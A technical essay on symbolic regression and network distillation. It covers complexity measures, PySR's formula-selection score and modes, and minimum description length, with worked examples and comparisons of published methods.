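The fraction is negligible for most values of x₀ but rises sharply wherever sin x₀ is close to 0.053. At the default weights the whole formula has a complexity of only 13, so a search can add a correction for a few isolated inputs with little increase in complexity. A measure based on smoothness would give the correction a much higher complexity score.

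The right complexity weight for each function depends on what the formula is for. *SymbolNet* focuses on running formulas on reconfigurable chips, where a tangent may take many more clock cycles than a sine. If the chip looks both functions up in a stored table, they may take one cycle each, and equal weights make sense.

An extreme case shows how much the operator set can do. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, proves that one operation,

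$$\operatorname{eml}(x,y)=\exp(x)-\ln(y),$$

is enough, together with the constant 1, to build everything on a scientific calculator. The exponential is eml(x, 1), with three nodes. The logarithm is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), with seven. In ordinary notation each has two. Likewise, exp(exp x) and x − y both have three nodes in ordinary notation, but with this operator the first has five and the obvious way to write the second, as eml(ln x, exp y), has eleven. Nobody would choose this language in order to read formulas, but it can express the same functions as a calculator, and it makes a double exponential simpler than a subtraction.

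### Two sines

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, compare two formulas that no adjustment of the weights can separate:

$$\sin(x_1)+\sin(x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sin(\sin(x_1+x_2)).$$

Both formulas have two sines, one plus sign and two variables. They both score 5 by node count and 9 by SymTorch's weights. But a physicist would expect to see the first far more often, because sums of sines describe overlapping waves, while a sine of a sine is rare in physics. It is rare partly because the argument of a sine is normally an angle and its output is not.

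Measures that account for nesting rate the sum as simpler than the nested version. Expressional complexity gives them 11 and 14, and the recursive measure gives them 8 and 65,536. The physicist also prefers the sum, but that preference comes from having seen many equations. A penalty on nesting would also count against exp(−x²/2), the core of the bell curve, even though it is familiar to scientists. Some methods try to learn preferences like the physicist's from collections of known formulas.

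A researcher can also forbid formulas that look implausible. PySR can limit the complexity of an operator's argument. With all complexity weights at 1, a limit of 3 for the sine would permit sin(x₁ + x₂) but exclude sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)). The PySR documentation recommends a similar restriction on exponents and describes it as very helpful for getting interpretable equations. Such a limit may well be reasonable, but if the network does compute an excluded formula, the search can no longer find it.

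### Whether an objective measure exists

Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known candidate for a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of operators. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For a formula, that means the length of the shortest program that computes its value from its inputs, with constants given to some fixed precision.

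The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved what is now known as the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

$$|K_A(f)-K_B(f)|\le c\quad\text{for every } f,$$

where K<sub>A</sub>(f) is the length of the shortest program for f in language A. The proof is short. One way to write a program in A is to write an interpreter for B and attach the shortest B program for f. The interpreter has the same length whatever f is, so K<sub>A</sub>(f) can exceed K<sub>B</sub>(f) by at most that length. The same argument works in the other direction.

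For large objects, this makes the choice of language unimportant. If two descriptions differ by a million bits and the interpreter takes ten thousand, the same description is shorter in both languages. Distilled formulas are too small for this guarantee to help. Picking each of seven nodes from a list of ten symbols takes about 23 bits, and two rival formulas may differ by only one or two nodes, or 3 to 7 bits. An interpreter usually takes hundreds of bits or more, so the theorem allows either formula to be the simpler one, depending on the language. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every object.

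Node count is less stable than this, because an expression tree can't define abbreviations. With a tangent operator, tan(tan(tan x)) has four nodes. Without one, each tangent has to be written as a sine divided by a cosine, which repeats the whole argument, and the formula grows to 29 nodes. Every further tangent more than doubles this larger size, so no constant bounds the difference between the two node counts. A programming language avoids this by defining the tangent once and reusing it.

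Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira call complexity "an inherently ambiguous notion", and Desmond calls its usual definitions largely arbitrary. Desmond prefers to measure complexity as a code length in nats, the same units as the fit. That length still depends on the operator set, as the tangent example was meant to show. A researcher can fix the operators and the measure before the search starts, which makes the choice public and lets anyone check the result, but both are still the researcher's choice.

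### Short, readable and smooth

Measures of simplicity disagree partly because "simple" can mean different things. A simple formula may be short, easy for a person to understand, or smooth, meaning that its output changes gradually. Each of these properties is useful for something, but a formula can have one without the others.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues tested understanding directly. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), they ran an online survey and received 2,672 answers from 334 people, recruited through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half asked for the formula's output or its graph, and half asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stayed bounded as one variable changed. People also rated their confidence. Virgolin and colleagues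 multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted the result, as a percentage, with

$$79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_{\text{o}}-3.4\,n_{\text{nao}}-4.5\,n_{\text{naoc}}.$$

Here ℓ is the node count, n<sub>o</sub> is the number of operations, n<sub>nao</sub> is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and n<sub>naoc</sub> is the number of times one of those is directly inside another. Length has little effect on the score. An extra addition adds one operation and two nodes, lowering the score by 0.9 points. Nesting one function in another lowers it by 4.5 points, as much as five extra additions. For example, the sum of two sines scores 69.8 and the nested version scores 65.3.

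When Virgolin and colleagues used this equation instead of node count to guide a search, the accurate formulas it found were often slightly longer, but they typically had fewer non-arithmetic functions and less nesting. The equation is useful evidence that length is a poor guide to readability, but its exact weights are quite uncertain. It explains only about half of the variation across 73 groups of answers. The survey formulas were small, so length might matter more in large ones, and they contained no logarithms or exponentials, which the later searches used. The questions also tested mental calculation, and someone who can't estimate exp(−x²/2) at x = 1.3 may still understand the formula immediately.

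Smoothness, or low nonlinearity, is a separate matter. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) objects that it is unclear how this helps anyone understand a model. A clearer benefit is safer behaviour outside the range of the data, which Vladislavleva tested on nine problems. The searches minimised the error along with either expressional complexity or the order of nonlinearity, in 50 runs each. Vladislavleva then tried all the resulting formulas on data that extended slightly beyond the training range, and counted those whose error was infinite, undefined or above 100.

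Using the order of nonlinearity led to fewer such failures than using expressional complexity on all nine problems. On one of them, a ratio of two polynomials, the failure rate was 15% instead of 55%. But the smoother formulas were bulkier, with an average expressional complexity 1.7 to 3 times as high. Alternating between the two measures from one generation to the next still reduced failures on all nine problems, and on most of them it kept the formulas nearly as compact as using expressional complexity alone.

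The benefit was less consistent for the most accurate formula from each run, which a researcher might be most tempted to report. On a problem with five variables, 42% of these formulas gave infinite or undefined errors when the search minimised nonlinearity, compared with 66% when it minimised expressional complexity. Among the rest, however, the median error was higher when minimising nonlinearity (0.64) than when minimising expressional complexity (0.28).

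Preferring smooth formulas also calls for caution when distilling a network, because the network may have sharp bends or sudden jumps, and a formula that smooths them away is less faithful to it. Smoothness was a reasonable criterion for eight of Vladislavleva's problems because their true functions were known and well behaved over the test range.

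## Picking one formula from the accuracy–complexity front

Once a researcher has fixed a complexity measure, the search returns a Pareto front, and someone still has to choose a formula from it. If one formula on the front is more accurate than another, it is also more complicated, so the choice depends on how large a cut in error is worth one more node. The errors and node counts don't determine that. Bartlett and colleagues remark that there are almost as many ways of striking the balance as there are symbolic regression programs. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, still call reliable automatic selection an open issue.

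### How much the choice matters

Formulas on the same front can behave very differently on new inputs. Fall and Gaba (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, ran PySR 100 times on twenty equations from SRBench, a standard benchmark collection, and measured the formulas' R² beyond the training range. R² is negative when a formula predicts worse than the average of the test values would. In 49 of the runs, the front contained both a formula with an R² above 0.5 and one with an R² below −10.

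One of Fall and Gaba's examples uses 50 noisy points from a quadratic, with x between −2 and 2. PySR's front contained no quadratic, but it did include exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808, with six nodes, and sin(0.167x + 0.608)·(x − 3.148), with ten. Between x = 3 and x = 5, the exponential has an R² of −43 and the longer formula has an R² of 0.48. Fall and Gaba treat the two as nearly tied on the training data, but the exponential's loss there (0.0102) is about seven times the other's (0.00139).

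Choosing the most accurate formula works badly when the data are noisy. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Symbolic Expressions for Model Selection*, collected 3,400 fronts from 34 regression problems and checked how often each of several rules picked the formula with the lowest error on held-out data. Choosing the formula with the lowest training error succeeded less than 1% of the time. The best rule, a ranking model trained on other fronts, succeeded about 10% of the time. The test was harsh because a front held 84 formulas on average and a near miss counted as a failure.

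### By eye, by size and by held-out error

Many researchers choose a formula by reading through the list. Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, mention that a person might look for a simple structure and sensible behaviour as the inputs become very large. Douven's two-model forecasting formula was chosen this way.

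A person choosing a formula can use knowledge that wasn't built into the search, for instance that a force should fade with distance. But the choice then depends partly on what that person expects. A physicist who expects an inverse-square law will probably choose the formula containing 1/r², and a colleague with other expectations may choose a different one. This is awkward for a distilled formula, which is meant to show what the network learned. Publishing the whole front at least lets readers see which formulas the researcher passed over.

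A complexity cap is easier to reproduce. The researcher sets a maximum size and takes the most accurate formula within it. Because error falls at every step along the front, this is always the largest formula on the front within the cap, so the choice of cap largely determines the formula. PySR's default cap is 30, and its *Features and Options* page recommends a limit mainly for speed, because long formulas take longer to test. Kronberger and colleagues capped most of their searches at 100 nodes. They raised the limit to 200 or 300 for some engineering datasets because early runs at 100 had shown no sign of overfitting (fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern).

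The usual way to guard against overfitting is to set some data aside, fit the formulas to the rest, and keep the formula with the lowest error on the held-out data. PySR has no built-in mode for this. In *How to select candidate equations using performance of test data more efficiently?* (2024), an online discussion about PySR, a user complained of having to do it by hand. Cranmer replied with a few lines of code that compute each formula's held-out error and pick the formula with the lowest.

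Kronberger and colleagues point out that holding data back has a drawback, because the formula's constants are never fitted to all the observations. This hardly matters with a trained network, which can generate as many extra points as needed. But held-out error then does little to limit length, because a network's outputs normally contain no random noise for a long formula to fit by mistake. If the original sample was dense, a formula that follows the network more closely on that sample will usually also do so on new points from the same range, so held-out error tends to favor the longest formulas.

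Held-out points test a formula more strictly when they come from a wider range than the training data. When no such points exist, Fall and Gaba estimate the slope and curvature of the data at each end of the training range and prefer formulas that match them. This rule beat PySR's choice on 15 of 20 equations that they had chosen to suit the method. It made no overall difference on the SRBench equations, where 60% of the chosen formulas scored an R² above 0.5 under either rule. Someone distilling a smooth network can calculate its slope at the ends of the training range directly, and can also query the network outside that range.

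### The sharpest bend

Another approach is to plot error against complexity and choose the formula at the bend, where the curve stops falling steeply. This formula achieves most of the available accuracy with little complexity.

The rule of picking the formula at the sharpest bend can fail, as it does in PySR's demonstration with the formula 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The loss falls from 42.4 to 3.4 at three nodes, where the formula is x₀², and barely changes at five. The sharpest bend is at three nodes on both ordinary and logarithmic axes, so the rule would return x₀² and omit the cosine term. It could never have picked the correct formula, which is last in the list, because a bend needs a point on either side.

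### The score and a worked example

PySR's score uses only the drop in loss leading up to a formula. For row j of the front,

$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}},$$

where row j − 1 is the next simpler formula and the logarithm is the natural one. The simplest formula has nothing to improve on, and PySR gives it a score of 0. The formula with the highest score wins.

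Here is an example with invented losses. The letters a, b and c stand for constants, and every node costs 1.

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ax | 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| sin x · sin x | 5 | 0.01 | **1.96** |
| a + x(b + cx) | 9 | 0.001 | 0.58 |

The calculation for sin x · sin x is −log(0.01/0.5)/(5 − 3) = 3.91/2 = 1.96. Since e^1.96 ≈ 7, going from ax to sin x · sin x divides the loss by about 7 for each node added, while going on to the quadratic divides it by only 1.8 per node. So sin x · sin x scores highest, although the quadratic's loss is ten times smaller.

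Now suppose the researcher gives each sine a complexity of 3, as SymTorch does by default. The complexity of sin x · sin x rises to 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 9. The quadratic contains no sine, so its complexity stays at 9. It also has a lower loss, so it dominates sin x · sin x, which drops off the front. The quadratic's score is now calculated relative to ax and rises to −log(0.001/0.5)/(9 − 3) = 1.04, so the quadratic is selected, even though no loss has changed.

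The winner can change even if both formulas stay on the front. If each sine has a complexity of 2, sin x · sin x has a total complexity of 7 and scores 0.98, while the quadratic scores 1.15 and wins. Adding a squaring operator would reverse this. The formula could then be written as the square of sin x, which has a total complexity of 5 even if each sine has a complexity of 3, and it would win again.

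A formula's score also depends on which other formulas the search happened to find. Suppose that, under the original complexity weights, the search also finds an eight-node formula with a loss of 0.0099, hardly better than sin x · sin x. The new formula's own score is almost zero. But the quadratic is now only one node away from its nearest simpler neighbour, so the quadratic's score rises from 0.58 to 2.29, enough to win. Since genetic searches are random, two runs could easily differ by a formula like this.

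The logarithm also matters, because it counts a fall in loss from 0.01 to 0.001 as equal to a fall from 1 to 0.1. According to PySR's *API Reference*, users can switch to a "linear" scale that replaces the log ratio with the plain difference between the losses. On that scale ax scores 0.250, sin x · sin x scores 0.245 and the quadratic 0.002, so ax wins. PySR provides the linear scale for losses that can be negative, such as those based on likelihoods, and it would be an odd choice for squared errors.

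### PySR's selection modes and the loss cut-off

PySR has three selection modes, and the score alone is not the default:

- "accuracy" picks the formula with the lowest loss.
- "score" picks the formula with the highest score.
- "best", the default, discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then picks the highest score among those left.

In the worked example, the lowest loss is 0.001, so the cut-off is 0.0015 and only the quadratic meets it. The default mode would therefore return the quadratic regardless of the complexity assigned to a sine. The "score" mode would return sin x · sin x if each sine had a complexity of 1.

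The cut-off guards against a weakness in the score, since a big early improvement can outweigh everything after it. If PySR's demonstration search had stopped before it found the exact formula, x₀² would have had the highest score, 1.26, although its loss was 14 times that of the eight-node formula x₀² + 2.457 cos(x₃). With the cut-off, the eight-node formula would have won.

But the cut-off depends on the loss of the most accurate formula on the list, which is also the longest. Adding a 20-node formula with a loss of 0.0005 to the worked example lowers the cut-off to 0.00075, which rules out the quadratic. PySR then returns the 20-node formula, even though its score of 0.06 is lower than every other formula's except the constant's. A higher size cap or a longer run can therefore change the default choice by adding one long formula. This is a particular risk with networks, because longer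 formulas can usually keep fitting a network's outputs a little better.

For example, in the SymTorch tutorial's spring network, the default rule could not select the correct spring law, whatever its score, because a longer formula on the list had less than half its error.

Anyone reporting "PySR's choice" should therefore give the selection mode and settings. For example, Fall and Gaba describe the exponential that extrapolated badly as PySR's default pick. But its loss was seven times that of another formula on the front, so the documented default would have discarded it. The "score" mode does not filter formulas by loss.

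### Two objections to the score

In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the rule scores only formulas on the front, so it can't choose the true formula if that formula lies even slightly off the front. This can easily happen with noisy data, because PySR's list keeps only one formula at each complexity, and a rival of the same size may have a slightly lower loss by chance.

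This is a serious objection, but it applies to every rule that picks from the front, including the bend and held-out error. To avoid it, a researcher has to also rank formulas that are not on the front, as Bartlett and colleagues do with exhaustive search.

They also object that the rule need not pick the true formula even with more data. They define the score using the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data under a formula. Each formula's log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points, so ten times as much data makes all the scores about ten times as large and leaves their order unchanged.

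PySR's default version uses the logarithm of the average loss, so its scores level off with more data instead of growing, but the objection still holds. Suppose the quadratic in the worked example is the true law, and its loss of 0.001 is measurement noise that no formula can remove. After a million more measurements, the four losses would still be about 1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001, and sin x · sin x would still have the highest score.

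The two versions are closely related. Kronberger and colleagues assume normally distributed errors and estimate the noise level from each formula's own errors. For m data points, the log-likelihood is then

$$-\tfrac{m}{2}\log(\text{loss})+\text{constant},$$

so PySR's score is the gain in log-likelihood per unit of complexity, divided by m/2. The division removes the effect of the amount of data.

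Under other criteria, more data can justify a more complex formula. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, subtracts a penalty of half the logarithm of m, the number of data points, for each constant. With 100 data points, the quadratic gains 115 units of log-likelihood over sin x · sin x, and the penalty for its three constants is 6.9. With 10,000 points, the gain is 11,500 and the penalty is 13.8. Because the gain grows faster than the penalty, any real improvement in fit outweighs the penalty with enough data, whereas under the score it may never do so.

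### The case for the score

The score takes almost no computation, because it needs only two numbers per formula and both are already in the search's output. In their comparative study, Soltani and colleagues describe how much computation the alternatives need. The Bayesian information criterion takes one pass through the data for each formula. Description length also needs a second derivative for each constant. A bootstrap estimate of the error requires refitting every formula to many simulated datasets, 200 in their version. For a front of twenty or thirty formulas, though, the first two also take little computation.

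A better argument for PySR's score is that it needs no noise model. Kronberger and colleagues note that the likelihood-based criteria can't be used with a loss that doesn't correspond to a likelihood. PySR's score works with any positive loss, and multiplying all the losses by the same number leaves it unchanged.

Bartlett and colleagues object to this property for measurements of the natural world, but it looks more like an advantage when the data come from a network and the researcher chooses the number of data points. The gaps between a network's outputs and a formula's are the same every time the researcher queries the same input, and similar at neighbouring inputs, so they are not random noise. A criterion that assumes independent errors would still count 2,000 queries as 2,000 separate pieces of evidence. Running the network for a few more seconds could produce 20,000, and the criterion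 would then favour a longer formula although the researcher had learned nothing new, whereas the score would hardly change.

Choosing the formula with the steepest drop is a rule of thumb, and that formula may not be the right one. Soltani and colleagues summarise a comparison by Ramlan and colleagues on 20 real-world datasets, in which neither the score nor any other criterion was consistently reliable.

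### When the choice of error changes the formula

All these rules use a given loss, but a researcher can often measure error in more than one way. The February 2026 falsification study by Kötz and colleagues shows the effect of this choice. In their test system, a neural-network controller set the current in a coil to float a magnet above it. They trained a second network to predict how fast the magnet's state changes at each moment, and distilled that network into a formula.

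The search minimised the error in the predicted derivatives (rates of change). By that measure, the best candidate had a complexity of 30, the size limit. Kötz and colleagues then simulated the system with each candidate and compared the resulting trajectories with recorded ones. By trajectory error, the best candidate had a complexity of 23. They removed candidates that were unstable in simulation or ignored the control input, then kept the one with the lowest trajectory error.

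The two errors can disagree because a simulation adds up derivatives over time. A small error that always points the same way can push the magnet off course, while larger errors in opposite directions may cancel. Errors in states that the magnet never visits don't affect the trajectory. Kötz and colleagues see the trajectory test as guarding against overfitting the derivatives and against needless complexity. The test was practical because they simulated only the finalists, not every formula the search tried.

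The two tests also have different targets. The derivative error measures fidelity to the network, which supplied the derivatives, while the trajectory error measures agreement with the magnet system, where the trajectories were recorded. This change of target may explain some of the shift from complexity 30 to 23, and simulating the network along the same trajectories would show how much. The magnet system is the right target for finding safety violations, but someone who wanted to know what the network computes would have less reason to prefer the formula of complexity 23.

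### Fronts with nothing missing

A selection rule can only choose from the formulas on the front, and a genetic search may miss better ones. Researchers usually judge symbolic regression programs against each other, so a program can rank first even if all of them missed the same better formula. Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, provide an absolute standard. For 34 SRBench datasets, they used exhaustive search to find the highest R² that any formula of a given length can reach. Comparing a program's front with theirs shows how far it falls short at each length. They also compared eight numerical methods for tuning constants, because even an exhaustive search can misjudge a formula if its constants are poorly tuned.

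The shortfall can be large even on easy problems, as Desmond's test on the normal curve showed. A gap in the front can also change which of the remaining formulas is selected. If the search in the worked example had missed sin x · sin x, the quadratic's score would have been 1.04 instead of 0.58, and PySR would have selected it in every mode. The output would not have shown that a five-node formula was missing.

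## Description length as a common unit for fit and simplicity

Description length measures a formula's errors and its complexity in the same unit, the amount of information needed to write them down, so the complexity added by each extra node can be weighed against the errors it removes. It suits measurements with known noise. A trained network's outputs have no noise, so the formula selected depends on two numbers that the researcher is free to choose.

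### A message in two parts

Suppose someone wants to send a table of measurements to a colleague who already knows the inputs. The sender could transmit every output in full, or could transmit a formula first and then only the corrections to its predictions. The length of the second kind of message is

$$L(D)=L(H)+L(D\mid H),$$

where D is the data and H, for "hypothesis", is the formula with its constants. The minimum description length principle, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, is to prefer the formula that makes the total shortest. A formula that fits perfectly needs no corrections but is probably very long. With no formula at all, the sender has to spell out every output.

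In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett and colleagues turned the principle into a number that a computer can calculate for any formula. They measure length in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An efficient code gives short names to likely outcomes and long names to unlikely ones, and the ideal length for an outcome of probability P is −log P, with the natural logarithm. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. In reverse, a message that is one nat shorter corresponds to a probability e ≈ 2.7 times as high. (Desmond shows that ranking formulas by description length is effectively the same as ranking them by Bayesian probability under a particular prior.)

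For the corrections, P is the probability of the data under the formula with its best-fitting constants. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, set out the usual case, in which the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For N data points and a mean squared error of MSE,

$$L(D\mid H)=\frac{N\cdot\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{N}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

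If σ is fixed, the second term is the same for every formula, so only the first affects the ranking.

### The cost of the tree

The sender sends the formula's shape by naming the symbol at each node of its expression tree. If the formula contains n different symbols, counting all adjustable constants as one, each name takes log n nats, so a tree with k nodes takes k log n nats.

Desmond's comparison of tan x with sin x / cos x shows how much description length can depend on the operator set. The first expression has two nodes and two symbols, so its description length is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats. The second has five nodes and four symbols (the division sign, sine, cosine and x), so its description length is 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.93 nats. The difference of 5.55 nats makes tan x 256 times as probable as sin x / cos x before any data are considered. A researcher who leaves tangent out of the operator set therefore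 lowers the function's prior probability by that factor.

Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. The formula doesn't count the list of symbols, which the receiver would also need, and a more efficient code would give common operators shorter names than rare ones.

A whole number c in the formula costs log c nats, which is slightly too little because the receiver also has to know where the number ends. The cost of the standard equation for the expansion of the universe, θ₀ + θ₁x³, depends on how the cube is written. With x·x·x, the formula has nine nodes and four symbols and costs 9 ln 4 = 12.48 nats. With a power, it has seven nodes and five symbols, if the 3 shares the symbol for constants, and costs 7 ln 5 + ln 3 = 12.36 nats. The saving of about 0.1 nats fits the small rise in the rankings that Bartlett and colleagues report for the shorter form.

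### The cost of a constant

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round it to a multiple of some step Δ. A constant θ is then about |θ|/Δ steps from zero, which takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats to send, plus log 2 for the sign. A coarser step shortens this part of the message but moves the constant away from its best value, which lengthens the corrections.

How much longer depends on the Fisher information, I, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves. Moving the constant by a small amount d adds about ½Id² nats to the corrections. Rounding to the nearest step gives an error anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and the average square of that error is Δ²/12. The average penalty is therefore IΔ²/24, and the best step is the one that minimises

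$$\frac{I\Delta^2}{24}-\log\Delta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives IΔ/12 = 1/Δ, so Δ = (12/I)<sup>½</sup>.

Suppose we fit the formula θx to 100 points spread evenly between x = −1 and x = 1, with σ = 0.1, and get θ = 2. The Fisher information is the sum of the x² values divided by σ², about 3,333, so the best step is 0.06. The constant is 33 steps from zero, and describing it takes 3.5 + 0.7 = 4.2 nats. With 10,000 points, the best step would be 0.006, and describing the constant would take 6.5 nats.

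Adding up all the parts, for a formula with p constants, gives Bartlett and colleagues' description length:

$$L(D)=-\log P(D\mid\hat\theta)+k\log n+\sum_j\log c_j+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\tfrac12\log I_{ii}+\log|\hat\theta_i|\right)-\tfrac p2\log 3.$$

The hats mark best-fitting values, and I<sub>ii</sub> is the Fisher information for the i-th constant. The last term combines the log 2 for each sign with the 12 from the rounding step. Any constant smaller than its own rounding step is set to zero and dropped from the count.

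The formula leaves out the average rounding penalty, which is half a nat per constant at the best rounding step. A later version, in Bartlett and colleagues' *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, restores this penalty and rounds the constants jointly, because a change in one can often offset a change in another.

### Why finely tuned constants cost more

If a slight change in a constant ruins the fit, the Fisher information is high, so the rounding step has to be small and the constant needs more digits. The table shows this effect in the supernova data. It splits the description lengths of three formulas for the squared expansion rate into their parts, in nats.

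| Formula | Errors | Tree | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀xˣ | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| θ₀ raised to the power θ₁ˣ | 701.88 | 5.49 | 12.64 | 720.02 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ (standard equation) | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The second and third formulas fit equally well and have two constants each, so a criterion that only counts constants could not distinguish them. But the second formula's constants take 3.8 more nats to describe. Its θ₁ is 1.14 and appears in an exponent on a base of 1,898, so raising θ₁ by 1% raises the predicted squared rate for the present day (x = 1) by about 9%. The same change to θ₁ in the standard equation raises it by 0.3%. The second formula still ranks above the standard equation because its tree takes 7 fewer nats to describe.

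The table also shows why θ₀xˣ came first. It fits worse than the standard equation by 4.3 nats, but its tree takes 5.5 fewer nats to encode and its constants take 3.7 fewer. Desmond converts the overall lead of 4.91 nats into a probability ratio of 136. That is a modest lead for a formula whose match with the standard equation may be a coincidence, and most of it comes from how the code assigns lengths to symbols.

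Researchers can also use description length to decide when to stop trying larger formulas. On both of Bartlett and colleagues' datasets, the best fit kept improving slightly as formulas grew, but the description length was lowest at five nodes.

### AI Feynman 2.0

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, had already measured formulas in bits. They train a network to reproduce a table of data, then run numerical experiments on the network to find the formula behind the data. Suppose the unknown function depends on x and y only through some combination of them, so that f(x, y, z) = g(h(x, y), z). Then at each point (x, y), the direction in the x–y plane along which f rises fastest is the same for every z. A table of data rarely contains the points needed to check this, but a smooth network has a gradient everywhere. If the check succeeds, the program replaces x and y with the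 single variable h, which makes the problem smaller.

In this scheme a whole number m takes log₂(1 + |m|) bits and the tree takes k log₂ n bits. The classical formula for kinetic energy, m × v × v / 2, uses four distinct symbols (n = 4) a total of six times (k = 6), plus the number 2, so it takes 6 log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 ≈ 13.6 bits. Udrescu and colleagues store every real constant to the same precision, 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about a billionth. Under their rules, 1.5 takes 30.6 bits as a real number and 3 bits as the fraction 3/2. Bartlett and colleagues object that this precision is arbitrary and heavily penalises real numbers, and they recommend using the Fisher information to set the precision for each constant. The objection is fair, since storing 1.5 as a real number takes more than twice as many bits as the whole kinetic-energy formula.

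Udrescu and colleagues also measure errors in bits, but they average them over the data points instead of adding them up. They plot this average against complexity on a Pareto front rather than combining the two into one total. Adding more data points therefore doesn't by itself shift the front, but one still has to choose a formula from it.

Their results include two warnings about short codes. On data for kinetic energy as a function of mass, speed and the speed of light c, the front contained Einstein's formula and the classical ½mv², as it should. Between them it contained

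$$mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\cos(v/c)}-1\right),$$

which has no physical meaning but happens to approximate Einstein's formula at low speeds.

The second warning concerns a network's own errors. Udrescu and colleagues trained a network on random samples to estimate the probability distribution of an electron's position in a hydrogen atom, then searched for a formula that matched the estimates. The true formula contains cos²θ, but the search selected cos(cos θ). After rescaling and shifting, the two differ by at most about 0.02, and the network's estimates were not accurate enough to distinguish them. With only multiplication and cosine available, cos(cos θ) takes 3 bits to describe, while cos θ × cos θ takes 7.9.

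### Outputs without noise

In Bartlett and colleagues' formula, the code length of every error depends on σ. For a physical measurement, σ describes the instrument's noise, but a network has no measurement noise.

Bartlett and colleagues, who invented the formula, have used other methods for noiseless data instead of applying the formula directly. When they tested programs on 100,000 exact points from the normal curve, they compared them by mean squared error, since "without uncertainties there is no likelihood". In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, they added random noise to each test function, with a standard deviation half that of the function's values.

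The third case is closest to distillation. Bartlett, Kammerer and colleagues (2023), in *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum*, fitted formulas to the output of a program that calculates how matter clusters in the universe. They praise description length for making the choice of formula unambiguous when data are noisy, but did not use it because their data were not noisy. They discarded formulas whose error was too large or differed much between the training and validation data, then picked one of the rest by eye.

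A researcher can still choose a value of σ and use the formula on a network, but doing so gives up one of the main attractions of the method. Soltani and colleagues credit description length with removing the need for an arbitrary weight between fit and complexity. It did so in their experiments because they had added the noise themselves and knew σ. For a network, the weight on the mean squared error is N/2σ², and the researcher chooses both N and σ.

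### How many samples it takes to change the winner

The following calculation comes from the bell-curve formula for errors, not from a published source. Suppose a longer formula costs ΔL more nats than a shorter one and lowers the mean squared error by δ. The better fit saves Nδ/2σ² nats on the corrections. The longer formula wins once this exceeds ΔL, so the break-even number of samples is

$$N=\frac{2\sigma^2\,\Delta L}{\delta}.$$

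With σ = 0.1, ΔL = 10 and δ = 0.0001, the two formulas break even at 2,000 samples. If the researcher queries the network 100,000 times, the better fit saves 500 nats, so the longer formula's total description is 490 nats shorter. That corresponds to odds of about 10<sup>213</sup> to 1 in its favor. Yet the two formulas could have typical errors of 0.1000 and 0.0995, a difference few readers would care about.

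The description length of the constants grows too slowly with the number of samples, N, to prevent this. Bartlett and colleagues note that the Fisher information grows in proportion to N, which adds ½ log N nats for each constant. If the longer formula has one extra constant, going from 2,000 to 100,000 samples adds ½ ln 50, or about 2 nats, for that constant, and the longer formula's total description length is still 488 nats lower than the shorter one's.

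The ranking depends on N and σ only through the ratio N/σ², because the Fisher information and the weight on the mean squared error are both proportional to it. Dividing σ by 10 therefore has the same effect as taking 100 times as many samples. The table shows the result for the same pair of formulas, with ΔL fixed at 10.

| σ | Break-even N | Longer formula's lead at N = 2,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
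| 0.01 | 20 | 990 |
| 0.03 | 180 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 18,000 | −8.9 |

The arithmetic is correct for the problem of sending N outputs in as few nats as possible. If N is large enough, though, the shortest message is the network itself. A small network with 10,000 weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes about 222,000 nats and needs no corrections. A formula with a mean squared error of 0.01 needs half a nat of corrections per output if σ is 0.1, so the network is the shorter description after about 440,000 outputs. Someone distilling a network wants a readable approximation, so the criterion stops being useful at some sample size below this.

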